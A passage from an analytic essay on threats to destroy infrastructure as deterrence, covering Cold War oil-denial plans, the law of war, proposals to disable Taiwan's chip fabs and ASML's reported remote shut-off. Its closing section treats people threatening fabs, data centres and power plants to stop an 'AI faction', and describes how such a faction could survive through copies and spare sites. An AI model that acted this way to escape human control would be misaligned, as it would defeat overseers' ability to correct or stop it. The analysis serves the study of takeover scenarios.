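To prepare for the embarrassment afterwards, the planners discussed letters to give the companies, including one that declared the two governments' intention "to seek diligently the approval of the Sheikh of Kuwait". Some of the companies wanted that letter at once, but officials suggested keeping it in government files. The National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option* concludes that the regional allies apparently never learned of the policy, although some American officials believed the allies would have approved of plugging the wells. According to Unredacted's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded,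 Documents Show* (2016), it isn't known whether the Saudi king had heard of the policy.

Secrecy kept the plan from the people best placed to stop it, but it also meant that nobody had won their cooperation. The Iraq Petroleum Company had already faced local resistance to demolitions during the Second World War. It carried out some with the help of troops but postponed others until the enemy was close. By then the Iraqi authorities, who had their own interest in the oil, had put guards on the installations and British staff under surveillance. The remaining demolitions could not be done, even though the order had been given and people were ready to obey it.

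Political change could also remove the access a plan depended on. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, Britain lost the company staff who were supposed to help its soldiers carry out the plan at the huge Abadan refinery. Planners turned to bombing the refinery, which they expected to kill many people, possibly in a neutral country. Britain asked the United States to share responsibility for the results, and Washington replied that a formal agreement was unnecessary. As the chance of destroying sites from the ground fell, British planners considered methods that would do far more harm to civilians, including nuclear weapons for targets in Iran and Iraq.

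The two governments also disagreed on how much to destroy. American plans were selective, and one version aimed to disable the facilities for 6 to 12 months so that the companies could restore them later. Britain planned to destroy the targets on its list completely, because it expected the Soviet army to wreck whatever was left before giving up Iraq. On the simple model of repair times, a 12-month repair denies a captor half the output if he stays for two years and a tenth if he stays for ten. The State Department also began to doubt whether plugging wells in the Gulf was worthwhile if Britain could not do the same in Iraq and Iran. An enemy who captures one usable field needs another less, so a gap in one partner's plan lowers V − W, the captor's loss from destruction, for both partners.

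Washington reconsidered the policy in a 1953 National Security Council draft, *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War*, which covered conserving the oil as well as denying it to an enemy. In 1957, according to IranWire, President Dwight Eisenhower replaced NSC 26/2 with a policy that emphasized plugging wells. The American military would use "direct action" to destroy wells if Soviet forces seized them, rather than rely on saboteurs to act before an invasion. A holder that can still strike the asset after losing it doesn't have to reach the site before the enemy or depend on the staff there to cooperate. But it needs forces that can get through, and the strike endangers everyone still working at the site.

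### What the law of war allows

The oil companies wanted written orders partly because they might have to defend the destruction in court. Soldiers and engineers may hesitate for the same reason, so legal doubt can lower t.

The main modern rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in wars between states. Article 54 bars parties to a war from attacking, destroying or removing things civilians need to survive, such as food, crops and drinking-water installations, to deny people their use. But a state defending itself against invasion may depart from the ban on its own territory, in areas it controls, where "imperative military necessity" requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces this exception in its database under *Attacks in case of military necessity*.

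Under Article 54, a government could lawfully destroy its own national water system to stop an invading army, if the need was great enough. The invading army could not use this exception to destroy the same system as it retreated. Article 54 places fewer limits on destroying an oilfield or factory that civilians don't need to survive, and a state has wide freedom to destroy such property of its own.

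Under Article 56, armies may not attack dams, dykes or nuclear power stations, even as military targets, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. There are exceptions, for example when a nuclear station gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article also forbids reprisals against these sites. *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022) discusses these limits in light of the fighting around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, which raised fears of a reactor accident.

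Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, which may not cover a country that breaches its own. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022) that the article would not prevent a state from breaching its own dam to flood an invader's path. In his view, the drafters chose "attack" over "destruction" to make this clear. On that reading, the article would not have forbidden the Soviet demolition of the Dnieper dam in 1941, had it existed then, although the flood killed thousands of Soviet citizens.

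*Study on Interpreting “Attack” on Protected Objects*, by Latsyba and Hryshko, gives a fuller account of the drafting. The Red Cross had proposed a ban on attacking or destroying these works. Belgium and the Netherlands wanted to preserve a state's rights on its own territory, and Sweden's delegate remarked that destroying a dam in the face of an invader could be part of a scorched earth policy. India objected that any such exception would put civilians' survival at risk. A working group then removed the word "destroy" without explaining why. Latsyba and Hryshko, writing about the 2023 destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam, argue that the delegates meant to exempt only a state with rightful title to the land, and that an occupying army would still be bound, even at a dam it controlled.

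Their argument fits what the delegates said better than a reading that exempts whoever holds the dam, but the final text doesn't spell out the limit. Article 56 probably doesn't forbid a lawful owner from wrecking its own dam or reactor. The owner would still have other duties, such as those under human rights law and those to neighbours whom the water or radiation might reach. China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States has never joined it and opposes Article 56, because its military wants to be able to attack power stations.

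Judges have been lenient towards a commander who destroys too much by mistake. Prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Rendulic with the wanton destruction of Finnmark. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which applied to him, allow an army to destroy enemy property only where the necessities of war urgently demand it. The United States Military Tribunal accepted that in hindsight the danger "did not actually exist", but asked only whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on what he knew. It acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others.

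The acquittal shocked Norwegians. Another court at Nuremberg had already convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, for the same burning. The Nuremberg Trials Project record sets out the argument that Rendulic had better information than he claimed, from intercepted radio messages, prisoners and probably agents left behind. If the standard is honest judgement, a commander who destroys infrastructure on a false alarm is unlikely to be convicted if he can say he feared the worst, so the law does little to discourage commanders from acting too readily.

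The same judges held that soldiers must obey only lawful orders and that a superior's command does not excuse a crime, although they would protect a subordinate who could not reasonably have known that the order was illegal. An engineer told to cut off a city's water may well wonder whether he could be punished for obeying. A government could raise t by settling the question in advance with a published law on who may give the order and in what circumstances.

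Such a law would be easier to write for deterrence than for compellence. Article 54 makes an exception for defence against invasion, so a state can invoke it when warning that it will destroy the waterworks before an invader can capture them. The state would have a much weaker case if it faced no invasion and threatened to destroy them by a set date unless the other side accepted its terms.

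## The proposals to disable Taiwan's chip fabs

Taiwan makes most of the world's computer chips, including almost all of the most advanced, according to TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil*. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading producer, makes chips that other firms design. China claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Some American strategists want Taiwan to warn Beijing that an invader would capture no working fabs, and others want the United States to ensure this.

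### The "Broken Nest" plan

In 2021, Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, thought that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought for it. A Chinese analyst with naval contacts had told them that China aimed to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They also thought that an American promise to fight was becoming less believable, and that keeping it might lead to nuclear war. In their US Army War College article, "Broken Nest," they therefore looked for ways to make Taiwan not worth conquering. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

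The main part of the plan was for Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China produced only 6 per cent of the chips it used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the destruction to halt its high-tech industries during the war and harm them for years afterwards.

They saw that Beijing might not believe this and proposed two remedies. Engineers could design a mechanism that would trigger automatically once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders could also declare publicly, well in advance, that they would not let an adversary capture the industry. They cited Fearon's work on leaders who lose standing at home when they back down in support of the second idea.

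The United States and its allies would meanwhile announce that they would take in Taiwan's chip engineers, and would work with Taipei on a plan to evacuate them quickly. McKinney said in a US Army War College podcast that a country can eventually rebuild lost machinery, but needs skilled people to do it. Evacuation would lower W, the value of the wrecked asset to China. It might also raise t, the chance that the staff act in time, because engineers who expect to be evacuated with their families would no longer depend on the fab for a living.

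McKinney and Harris also proposed penalties that don't involve Taiwan's own fabs. Taiwan would publicize plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland and prepare its people for guerrilla war. Washington would arrange sanctions with South Korea and other allies to stop chip exports to China, and might hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia would be free to build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris wrote that none of these penalties alone would deter an invasion, but all of them together might.

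Finally, Washington would assure Beijing that leaving Taiwan alone would not mean losing it for good. Washington would restate that the island's status is undetermined and that the United States has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force.

McKinney and Harris call all this deterrence by punishment. In the podcast, McKinney twice said "denial" by mistake, and the transcript includes his corrections.

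### How much of the prize is in the fabs

Eric Chan, of the US Air Force, published a reply in the same journal. Roger Cliff, a specialist on the Chinese military, summarized and assessed Chan's objections in a later US Army War College podcast. Chan doubted that stronger American defences would start an arms race, since China had been arming fast for 25 years while the United States was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also thought the proposed reassurances were empty because they were already American policy. Taiwan was not drifting towards independence, as polls consistently found that most people there wanted to keep things as they were.

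His third objection is that any war over Taiwan would damage China's economy so much that losing the Taiwanese and Chinese chip industries would add little. Cliff agrees. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 per cent of its economy, and they would very likely stop.

But a penalty can be small beside the others and still settle the matter, if the others are almost enough. The model shows when that happens. Let V, the value to Beijing of Taiwan with working fabs, be 100, and let W, its value with ruined ones, be 80. In peacetime China gets chips from Taiwan that are worth 10 to it, so by staying away it gives up 90. Everything else it would lose by invading, from soldiers to export markets, goes into c. China then stays away if

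90 ≤ c + 20p.

The threat to destroy the fabs can make a difference only if c is at least 70 but below 90. Below 70, even certain destruction won't stop an invasion, and at 90 or more China stays away without the threat. If c is 75, for example, p has to be at least 0.75, but a holder with w, t and s all at 0.8 reaches only 0.51. These invented figures support McKinney and Harris's view that the plan has to be a package, and they show how much deterrence depends on the rest of that package.

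Cliff's argument suggests that the fabs are indeed a modest part of what China would gain by taking Taiwan. China already has nearly all the material benefits of unification, because trade and travel across the strait are largely free. The missing benefit is symbolic, since a leader who brought Taiwan back could expect to be remembered as a national hero, even if the fabs were destroyed. Cliff also doubts that an outsider can calculate how much China's leaders would sacrifice for Taiwan, especially if they thought they were about to lose it forever.

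McKinney and Harris anticipated this. They accept that China might one day invade whatever the consequences, but point out that it has put up with the status quo for decades. Its leaders have also set targets for modernizing the country by 2035 and 2049, which an economic crisis would prevent them from meeting.

Beijing answered that unification is not about TSMC. It had reason to say so even if it wanted the fabs, because admitting an interest in them would have strengthened the threat to disable them. Still, history supports its answer, since China's claim to the island predates TSMC's founding in 1987. McKinney and Harris quote Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would refuse Taiwan if offered it then, because the counter-revolutionaries there made it "not wantable".

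China might even benefit from wrecked fabs. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that China could take the island and so end America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. America would lose its supply of chips whether the fabs were captured intact or destroyed. If that loss is worth 8 to China, V and W both rise by 8. The threat still adds at most 20, which with a c of 75 makes 95, less than the 98 China now gives up by staying away. Even certain destruction would then fail to deter an invasion. Germany had a similar interest at Maikop, because losing the oil wells hurt the Soviet Union even though they were wrecked.

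The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* also concludes that American reliance on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a major stake in peace but does not make war less likely.

### Whose decision it would be

Taiwan's government would have to give the order, or let the mechanism run, after the invasion had begun. It would face the same choice as Mara with her water pump. Wrecking the fabs would mainly protect the United States and its allies from the harm China could do with them, but the people of Taiwan would have to go on living there without their most important industry. This suggests that w, the chance that the holder gives the order, is low.

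McKinney and Harris concede that a scorched-earth strategy won't appeal to the Taiwanese, but reply that a war between the United States and China would be far worse for them. This is a good reason for Taiwan to prefer the plan beforehand, but not to carry it out once the threat has failed, because the only choice left is whether the conquered island still has its fabs.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so destroying TSMC in wartime would help China. Losing that supply could matter a good deal in a long war, but it would matter little in a short one because Taiwan would fight with the missiles it already had.

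An automatic mechanism has a related and seemingly more serious problem, which is that it would destroy the fabs when the invasion began, before anyone knew whether Taiwan had lost. Cliff concluded in a 2015 study that China could not conquer the island in the near term, and if he was right, the mechanism might have ruined fabs that Taiwan would have kept. Suppose the defenders have a 0.4 chance of winning, and working fabs are worth 50 to the Taiwanese if Taiwan stays free and 10 if it doesn't. Destroying the fabs at the start loses them 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 on average. Waiting until defeat is certain loses them 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, but by then Chinese troops may be inside the fabs.

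The mechanism would also be vulnerable to salami tactics. China could first blockade Taiwan or seize a small outlying island, and neither would clearly justify destroying the country's main industry. A false alarm could also lead to the fabs being destroyed when there was no invasion.

The estimated economic losses from disabling Taiwan's fabs are ruinous. A 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, forecast that US output would fall by 11 per cent if chips stopped coming from Taiwan, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, said in 2023 that blowing up TSMC would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy within a year. Only China's own losses help to deter it, and most of the losses in these estimates would fall on Taiwan's friends and customers,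 which counts against w in the model.

Taiwanese officials have publicly rejected proposals to disable the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that destroying TSMC was unnecessary because China could not run it without foreign equipment. In May 2023 an American congressman, Seth Moulton, mentioned the idea of blowing up the company's plants but said he was not promoting it. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the country's facilities. Francois Wu, the deputy foreign minister, told AFP that the best way to protect the industry was to "prevent the war".

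Taiwan could have secret plans, of course, but those would not deter Beijing, which has heard it disown the threat.

Some Americans have proposed that the United States, rather than Taiwan, decide whether to disable the fabs. Robert O'Brien, President Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, said that Chinese control of TSMC would amount to control of the world economy, and that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands, according to 蕃新聞's Taiwanese press overview *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* ("Would America or China destroy TSMC in a war?", 2026). In 2023 O'Brien compared keeping the fabs from China to Churchill's attack on the French fleet. When journalists took him to mean that America would blow up the fabs, he clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy Taiwan and TSMC.

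Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, had argued repeatedly as a private citizen that TSMC should be disabled or destroyed if China invaded, and that the choice should not be left to Taiwan.

An American threat gets around Taiwan's reluctance, since Washington would lose less from the destruction than Taipei would. 蕃新聞 calls this line of American thinking, roughly, "the destroy-Taiwan theory". Unlike a Taiwanese threat, an American one may make Taiwanese people less willing to fight beside their main ally, if they believe it plans to bomb their biggest company. If Beijing expects weaker resistance as a result, c falls, and the threat could make an invasion more attractive overall.

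蕃新聞 reports that in August 2026 a Beijing social media account on Taiwan affairs discussed how to treat TSMC after unification. It recommended protecting the company's independence, connecting it to the huge mainland market and sharing the gains with smaller firms. It also addressed owners worried about their property, specialists who want to advance in their careers and families who want a stable life. A demolition would need these people's cooperation, and promises they believed could lower both w and t. The account is not the Chinese government, and its plans for TSMC don't show that Beijing would invade to get the company.

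### The reported remote shut-off

Disabling the fabs remotely from the Netherlands would not depend on people in Taiwan being willing to act. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Each is about the size of a city bus and sells for more than €200 million.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded. According to the version in the Bangkok Post, two anonymous sources said that American officials had privately expressed concern about what would happen to the industry in an attack. Two others said that ASML had reassured officials about its ability to disable the machines when the Dutch government asked. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. The machines need regular servicing and updates, and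 the sources said that ASML can force a shut-off as part of that work. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American departments that Bloomberg asked did not reply.

The evidence for the switch is what a few unnamed people said about a private assurance. Nobody has confirmed the switch on the record or demonstrated it in public. The sources attribute the capability to ASML. Later accounts, including *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), describe it as a joint development by ASML and TSMC, which goes further than the sources did. The story also does not reveal who would give the order or whether the company would need a government's permission.

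If the report is true, it probably raises t a lot, because nobody would have to stay behind at the fab to disable the machines. It might also raise w, because a shut-off disables the machines without wrecking them, so whoever orders it has less to regret if the invasion fails. If only ASML could restore them, which is a reasonable guess but not part of the report, Taiwan could get its industry back and China could not. That would be better for a holder than the demolition McKinney and Harris proposed.

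The chance that the shut-off would work, s, is harder to estimate because the only evidence is the company's own assurance. The shut-off also applies only to EUV machines. Taiwan makes many older kinds of chip without them, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, put a chip made on earlier ASML machines into a smartphone in 2023.

The shut-off is also incomplete as a threat, because no government has said it would use it. Beijing has learned from a newspaper that a foreign company may be able to carry it out, much as German officials learned from Hägglöf that Sweden could disable its mines.

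### Whether a captured fab would stop anyway

According to the same report, EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, which may matter more than the switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. Bloomberg took this as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order, while Pham and Scholten read it as a remark about suppliers. Pham and Scholten's reading is better, because Liu went on to describe the plants' constant dependence on materials, parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. Taiwan's economics ministry has likewise argued, according to 蕃新聞, that a shortage of foreign materials and unsteady electricity would soon paralyse a fab even if no bomb fell on it.

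Pham and Scholten develop the argument most fully. The two political scientists argue that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. ASML's machines contain German light sources and lenses, the chip-design software is mostly American, and many of the special chemicals are Japanese. They compare this to the *testudo*, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They reject the usual idea of a "silicon shield", in which TSMC protects Taiwan because nobody can do without its chips. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, it would invite an invasion, because China could seize the plants and take the lead in the industry. Japan went after the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies for that reason.

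Cutting off a captured fab's supplies has an advantage over demolishing it, because one country's refusal may be enough. The plan for Middle Eastern oil needed every partner to agree, so each additional partner made success less likely. Suppose the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States each have a 0.7 chance of cutting off a captured fab. If they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is only 0.24, but the chance that at least one does is 0.99. One refusal is enough only if China cannot replace what that country supplies. The four also wouldn't decide independently, because China could put pressure on all of them at once through its control of rare earth minerals.

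An embargo would also have to last through elections, lobbying by the companies that lose sales, and the wish to get chips flowing again, whereas a demolition happens only once. China would plan to keep Taiwan permanently, so it could wait. Recent American policy gives reason to doubt that the United States would keep an embargo in place. According to Pham and Scholten, the Trump administration lifted its limits on exports of chip-design software in July 2025 and relaxed the rules on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, in January 2026.

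To allow for all this, we can set the chance that the embargo holds at 0.8. The captured fabs would be worth 20 to China if they ran, so their average value is now 0.2 × 20 = 4. V drops to 84 while W stays at 80, so destroying the fabs adds at most 4 to what deters China, and about 2 when p is 0.51.

| Assumption | V | W | T | c that deters with no threat to the fabs | c that deters if destruction is certain |
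|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured fabs would run | 100 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Suppliers would probably stop them | 84 | 80 | 74 | 74 | 70 |
| The same, with a chip embargo already in place | 84 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 78 |

When c is 75, deterring China in the first row takes a destruction threat that Beijing thinks is at least 75 per cent likely to be carried out. In the second row, Taiwan doesn't have to threaten its own industry, because the foreign suppliers deter China almost as well as certain demolition would.

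The fabs' dependence on suppliers also weakens the case for an American attack on them. If Chinese use of the fabs would do the United States 50 units of harm, but there is only a one-in-five chance that they would run, the expected harm is 10 units. Bombing a partner's factories could easily do more harm than that to America's other alliances.

Demolition would still do some things that an embargo can't. It would stop China from running the older production lines, which depend less on foreign machines, and from taking the advanced ones apart to study them. It would also protect against the embargo collapsing after a few years. These gains seem small compared with what Taiwan would lose, though a reader who expects the allies to lose interest quickly could reasonably put the 0.8 much lower. At 0.3, destroying the fabs could again add as much as 14.

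The National Interest proposed a chip embargo on China as a better way to get the effect McKinney and Harris wanted. An embargo that begins only if China invades fits that purpose, but one already in force leaves China with less to lose by invading, a danger that Pham and Scholten stress. In the third row of the table, the embargo cuts the value of the chips China gets from Taiwan from 10 to 2. China then gives up more by staying away, and c has to reach 82 to deter it.

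Export controls also push China to replace foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030, and report that its attempts still have problems with yield and reliability. They want narrower controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them, which would provide some of the assurance that a threat needs to be effective. They admit that someone who expects a war soon might prefer to keep China's technology as far behind as possible. By contrast, each sale of an H200 to China gives it a little more reason to keep the fabs running, because TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan. American officials had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies by mid-2026.

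Pham and Scholten find that what countries trade matters more for peace than how much they trade. They argue that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022 because the goods involved were mainly oil, gas and farmland, which a conqueror can use. No country has yet tried to conquer a major chip producer, so none of this has been tested on a chip industry.

Foreign inputs also offer less protection against a blockade, in which Chinese troops never enter a fab and so never trigger the threat to destroy it. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former head of the American chipmaker Intel, warned that a disruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the economics ministry dismissed his concern and called the chip supply chain resilient. The ministry tells customers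 that the industry can withstand shocks, but tells Beijing that it would collapse as soon as fighting began. Both claims could be true of different emergencies, but each makes the other a little harder to believe.

### New fabs abroad

Estimates of what Taiwan's fabs are worth will change as TSMC builds elsewhere. The company began with three plants in Arizona and, according to Jacobs, agreed under pressure from Washington to add four more by 2028. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion of American investment. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) puts the total at $250 billion for ten plants.

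If the United States can make more of its own advanced chips, it loses less when Taiwan's fabs stop. China then gains less from hurting the United States, which makes an invasion slightly less attractive. But the United States may also be less willing to fight for Taiwan if it needs the island less, as Pham and Scholten warn, and that would lower c. This second effect could easily be larger. In the first row of the table, raising p from 0.5 to 1 adds 10 to what deters China, and a drop of 10 in c cancels that. American officials might also find it easier to order an attack on Taiwan's fabs once they had a replacement at home, so w for an American threat could rise just as the island's other protection weakened.

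Goldstein expects the investment to have the opposite effect. He thinks it could come to look like a large bribe that gives Washington an economic interest in defending Taiwan, and he argues that protecting TSMC's plants there can't justify a war with China. His worry makes most sense if the Arizona plants keep depending on Taiwan for research and the newest techniques, as Taiwan's government intends. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports the government's promise to keep the best technology on the island. In February the vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, had called an American demand for 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip capacity "impossible", according to *Тайвань наотрез отказывается отдавать США производство передовых чипов* (2026) on the Russian trade site CNews, which cited Reuters.

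The new plants will change the balance only slowly this decade. Jacobs reports that projects under way should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but that the United States would still make only about 10 per cent of the world's chips.

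## What the loss of fabs, data centres or power plants would cost AI systems and people

People could threaten to destroy fabs, data centres or power plants to keep an AI faction from capturing them. Losing this infrastructure might hurt the faction more than losing Taiwan's fabs would hurt China. China could wait years for the fabs to run again, because its claim to the island doesn't depend on them, but the faction's members are programs that need chips and electricity to run at all.

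An AI faction would feel some of these losses sooner than others, and could replace some facilities more easily. People would suffer from all of the losses, though not equally. No AI faction has lost any of these facilities, so the evidence comes from accidents, a winter storm and two wars.

### Fabs and the chips already installed

If a fab were destroyed, the chips already in data centres would keep working. A faction would lose only the chips it expected to receive later.

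Suppose a faction has 100 units of computing capacity and gets 5 more each month, all from one fab. If the fab closes for good, the faction has 5 per cent less capacity after a month than it would have had (100 units instead of 105), and 38 per cent less after a year (100 instead of 160). Chips also wear out. If one of the original units fails each month, 88 are left after a year and 40 after five years.

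If engineers can repair the fab in three months, the faction falls 15 units behind and stays there. That shortfall is 13 per cent of what it would otherwise have had after three months, 9 per cent after a year and 2 per cent after ten years. A faction in a hurry can do without the fab, and a very patient one can wait for the repairs. The loss is worse for a more patient faction only if the damage is close to permanent.

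Accidents give some idea of how long repairs take. On 19 March 2021 a machine caught fire at the Naka Factory in Hitachinaka, Japan, a fab owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars and industry. The fire stopped the whole production line, although it burned about 5 per cent of the clean room on one floor and 11 machines, or 2 per cent of those in the building, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021).

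Renesas's Naka factory restarted 29 days after the fire at just under a tenth of its former capacity. In *UPDATE 6* (2021), Renesas said it hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May. It did so on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, according to *UPDATE 10* (2021), and did not expect shipments to recover until the third week of July. The fire reduced operating profit by 23.9 billion yen, or about €180 million, according to Evertiq's *Renesas tally up the costs of the Naka factory fire*.

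Earthquakes have done much less harm to Taiwan's fabs. TSMC had restored more than 80 per cent of its facilities the day after a large earthquake in April 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Over 80% of Facilities Restored"*. Another struck in January 2025, and TrendForce (2025) cites a Taiwanese report that production was largely normal two days later. TSMC (2025) scrapped some unfinished wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, and estimated its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion, or about 13 hours of its revenue that month.

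Losing electricity for a few days can stop a fab for longer than an earthquake can. During a severe freeze in February 2021, the city utility in Austin, Texas, asked large users to shut down. Samsung's fab there stopped on 16 February and did not return to normal until the end of March. The company lost between 300 and 400 billion won, or roughly $300 million.

Nobody was trying to ruin these fabs, so deliberate destruction would probably take much longer to repair. Renesas eventually counted 23 affected machines and expected to replace 17 in April. Its percentages imply that the building held about 550. At 17 a month, replacing all 550 would take 32 months. This estimate is crude because suppliers might deliver faster with more notice, or much more slowly if every fab needed machines at once. But it is close to the time needed to build a fab from scratch. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona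 plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

A faction of AI systems might make repairs faster or slower than people would. Very capable systems could perhaps design replacement parts or organize the work better. But they would have to manage without suppliers, who had good reason to help Renesas but would have none to help the faction. TSMC's fabs depend on such suppliers even when nothing is broken.

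Other fabs can sometimes replace the lost production. Renesas estimated that its other plants or outside manufacturers could make about two-thirds of the products from the burned building, though a worldwide chip shortage kept them from taking over all of this work immediately. Far fewer other fabs can make the most advanced chips, which AI systems use most.

People would also lose future chips, and the new cars, medical equipment and computers that need them. The estimates for Taiwan suggest that the damage to the world economy could be enormous. But existing devices would keep working, so the loss would affect people about as slowly as it affected the faction.

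### Data centres and the argument from copies

A data centre's users notice its loss within hours. In early March 2026, just after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage. AWS rents out computing, and banking apps and company services across the region stopped working.

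According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, AWS had restored only five services at each of its two Gulf locations after six months. More than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

Even so, most of the customers were running again long before the buildings were. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes AWS as saying that most had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI system could do the same, because it is software and can run on any suitable computers that hold a copy. Destroying one data centre therefore removes computing capacity but not an AI system that has copies elsewhere.

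Backup copies help only if they are stored where the damage doesn't reach. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. AWS builds each region from several separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the damage in Bahrain had spread to more than one. If attacks on three sites each have a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of losing all three is 0.125 when the results are independent, but 0.5 when a single campaign reaches either all the sites or none.

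Ukraine showed how quickly several sites can fail together. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, after Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that the first, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model. *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (Infobae, 2026) places another of the company's supercomputers at the third site, in Vladimir. If both reports are right, Ukraine hit the sites housing all three supercomputers within four days.

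After the first Ukrainian strike on one of its data centres, Yandex moved its work to others. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these were operating normally, though customers had trouble getting new capacity. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that after the third strike, Yandex described its remaining infrastructure as unstable and its cloud platform as running in emergency mode. The owner of a small dating app could not reach his backup database because he had kept it with Yandex too.

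A copy also needs spare computers to run on. Suppose a faction has ten equal data centres and uses 70 per cent of their capacity. It can lose three and still do all its work on the other seven. Each loss after that takes away a seventh of its original work. An analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site* likewise said that Yandex could shift its load between sites only as long as the attacks didn't continue.

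A threat to wreck a data centre is weaker if other sites can replace it, just as a second railway weakened the Swiss threat to the tunnels. To compensate, people would have to threaten many sites at once, which requires more owners and governments to act together.

A faction may still want to avoid losing a data centre even if copies of its AI systems survive elsewhere. A holder can bargain with an AI system without being able to wipe it out, just as Mara can bargain with Tom without being able to kill him. She only has to be able to take away more than he would lose by accepting her terms. A system that survives on a tenth of its former hardware may think more slowly, run fewer copies of itself or fall behind a rival, and it could give up a good deal to avoid that. It might also lose whatever it had learned since it last made a copy. How much this matters to a faction depends on its goals,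 which nobody can know in advance.

The loss would also depend on the size of the site. The Vladimir site drew 40 to 50 megawatts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. An AI complex planned in Abu Dhabi would need 5 gigawatts, at least a hundred times as much. AI computing capacity costs an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt, mostly because of the chips, so the full complex could cost $250 billion. A faction that relied on one such complex would have few substitutes for it. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began to consider spreading the complex over many sites, as EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. A faction with time to build could protect itself in the same way.

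How much people would lose depends on who else uses the data centre. The Sasovo site held the two AI supercomputers, but services that Russia's national railway and a large mobile phone company relied on also went down after the strike there. The strikes disrupted banking apps, taxi bookings and supermarket chains, and also affected people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. People would lose little from the destruction of a data centre that only one faction used. A threat to destroy such a site would therefore pass the holder's test more easily than a threat to destroy one that banks also rely on.

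### Power plants and everyone else on the grid

A data centre that loses grid power is useless once its backup supply runs out. Power plants would be the obvious thing to threaten if the same grid didn't also supply hospitals, water pumps and the refrigerators that keep food safe.

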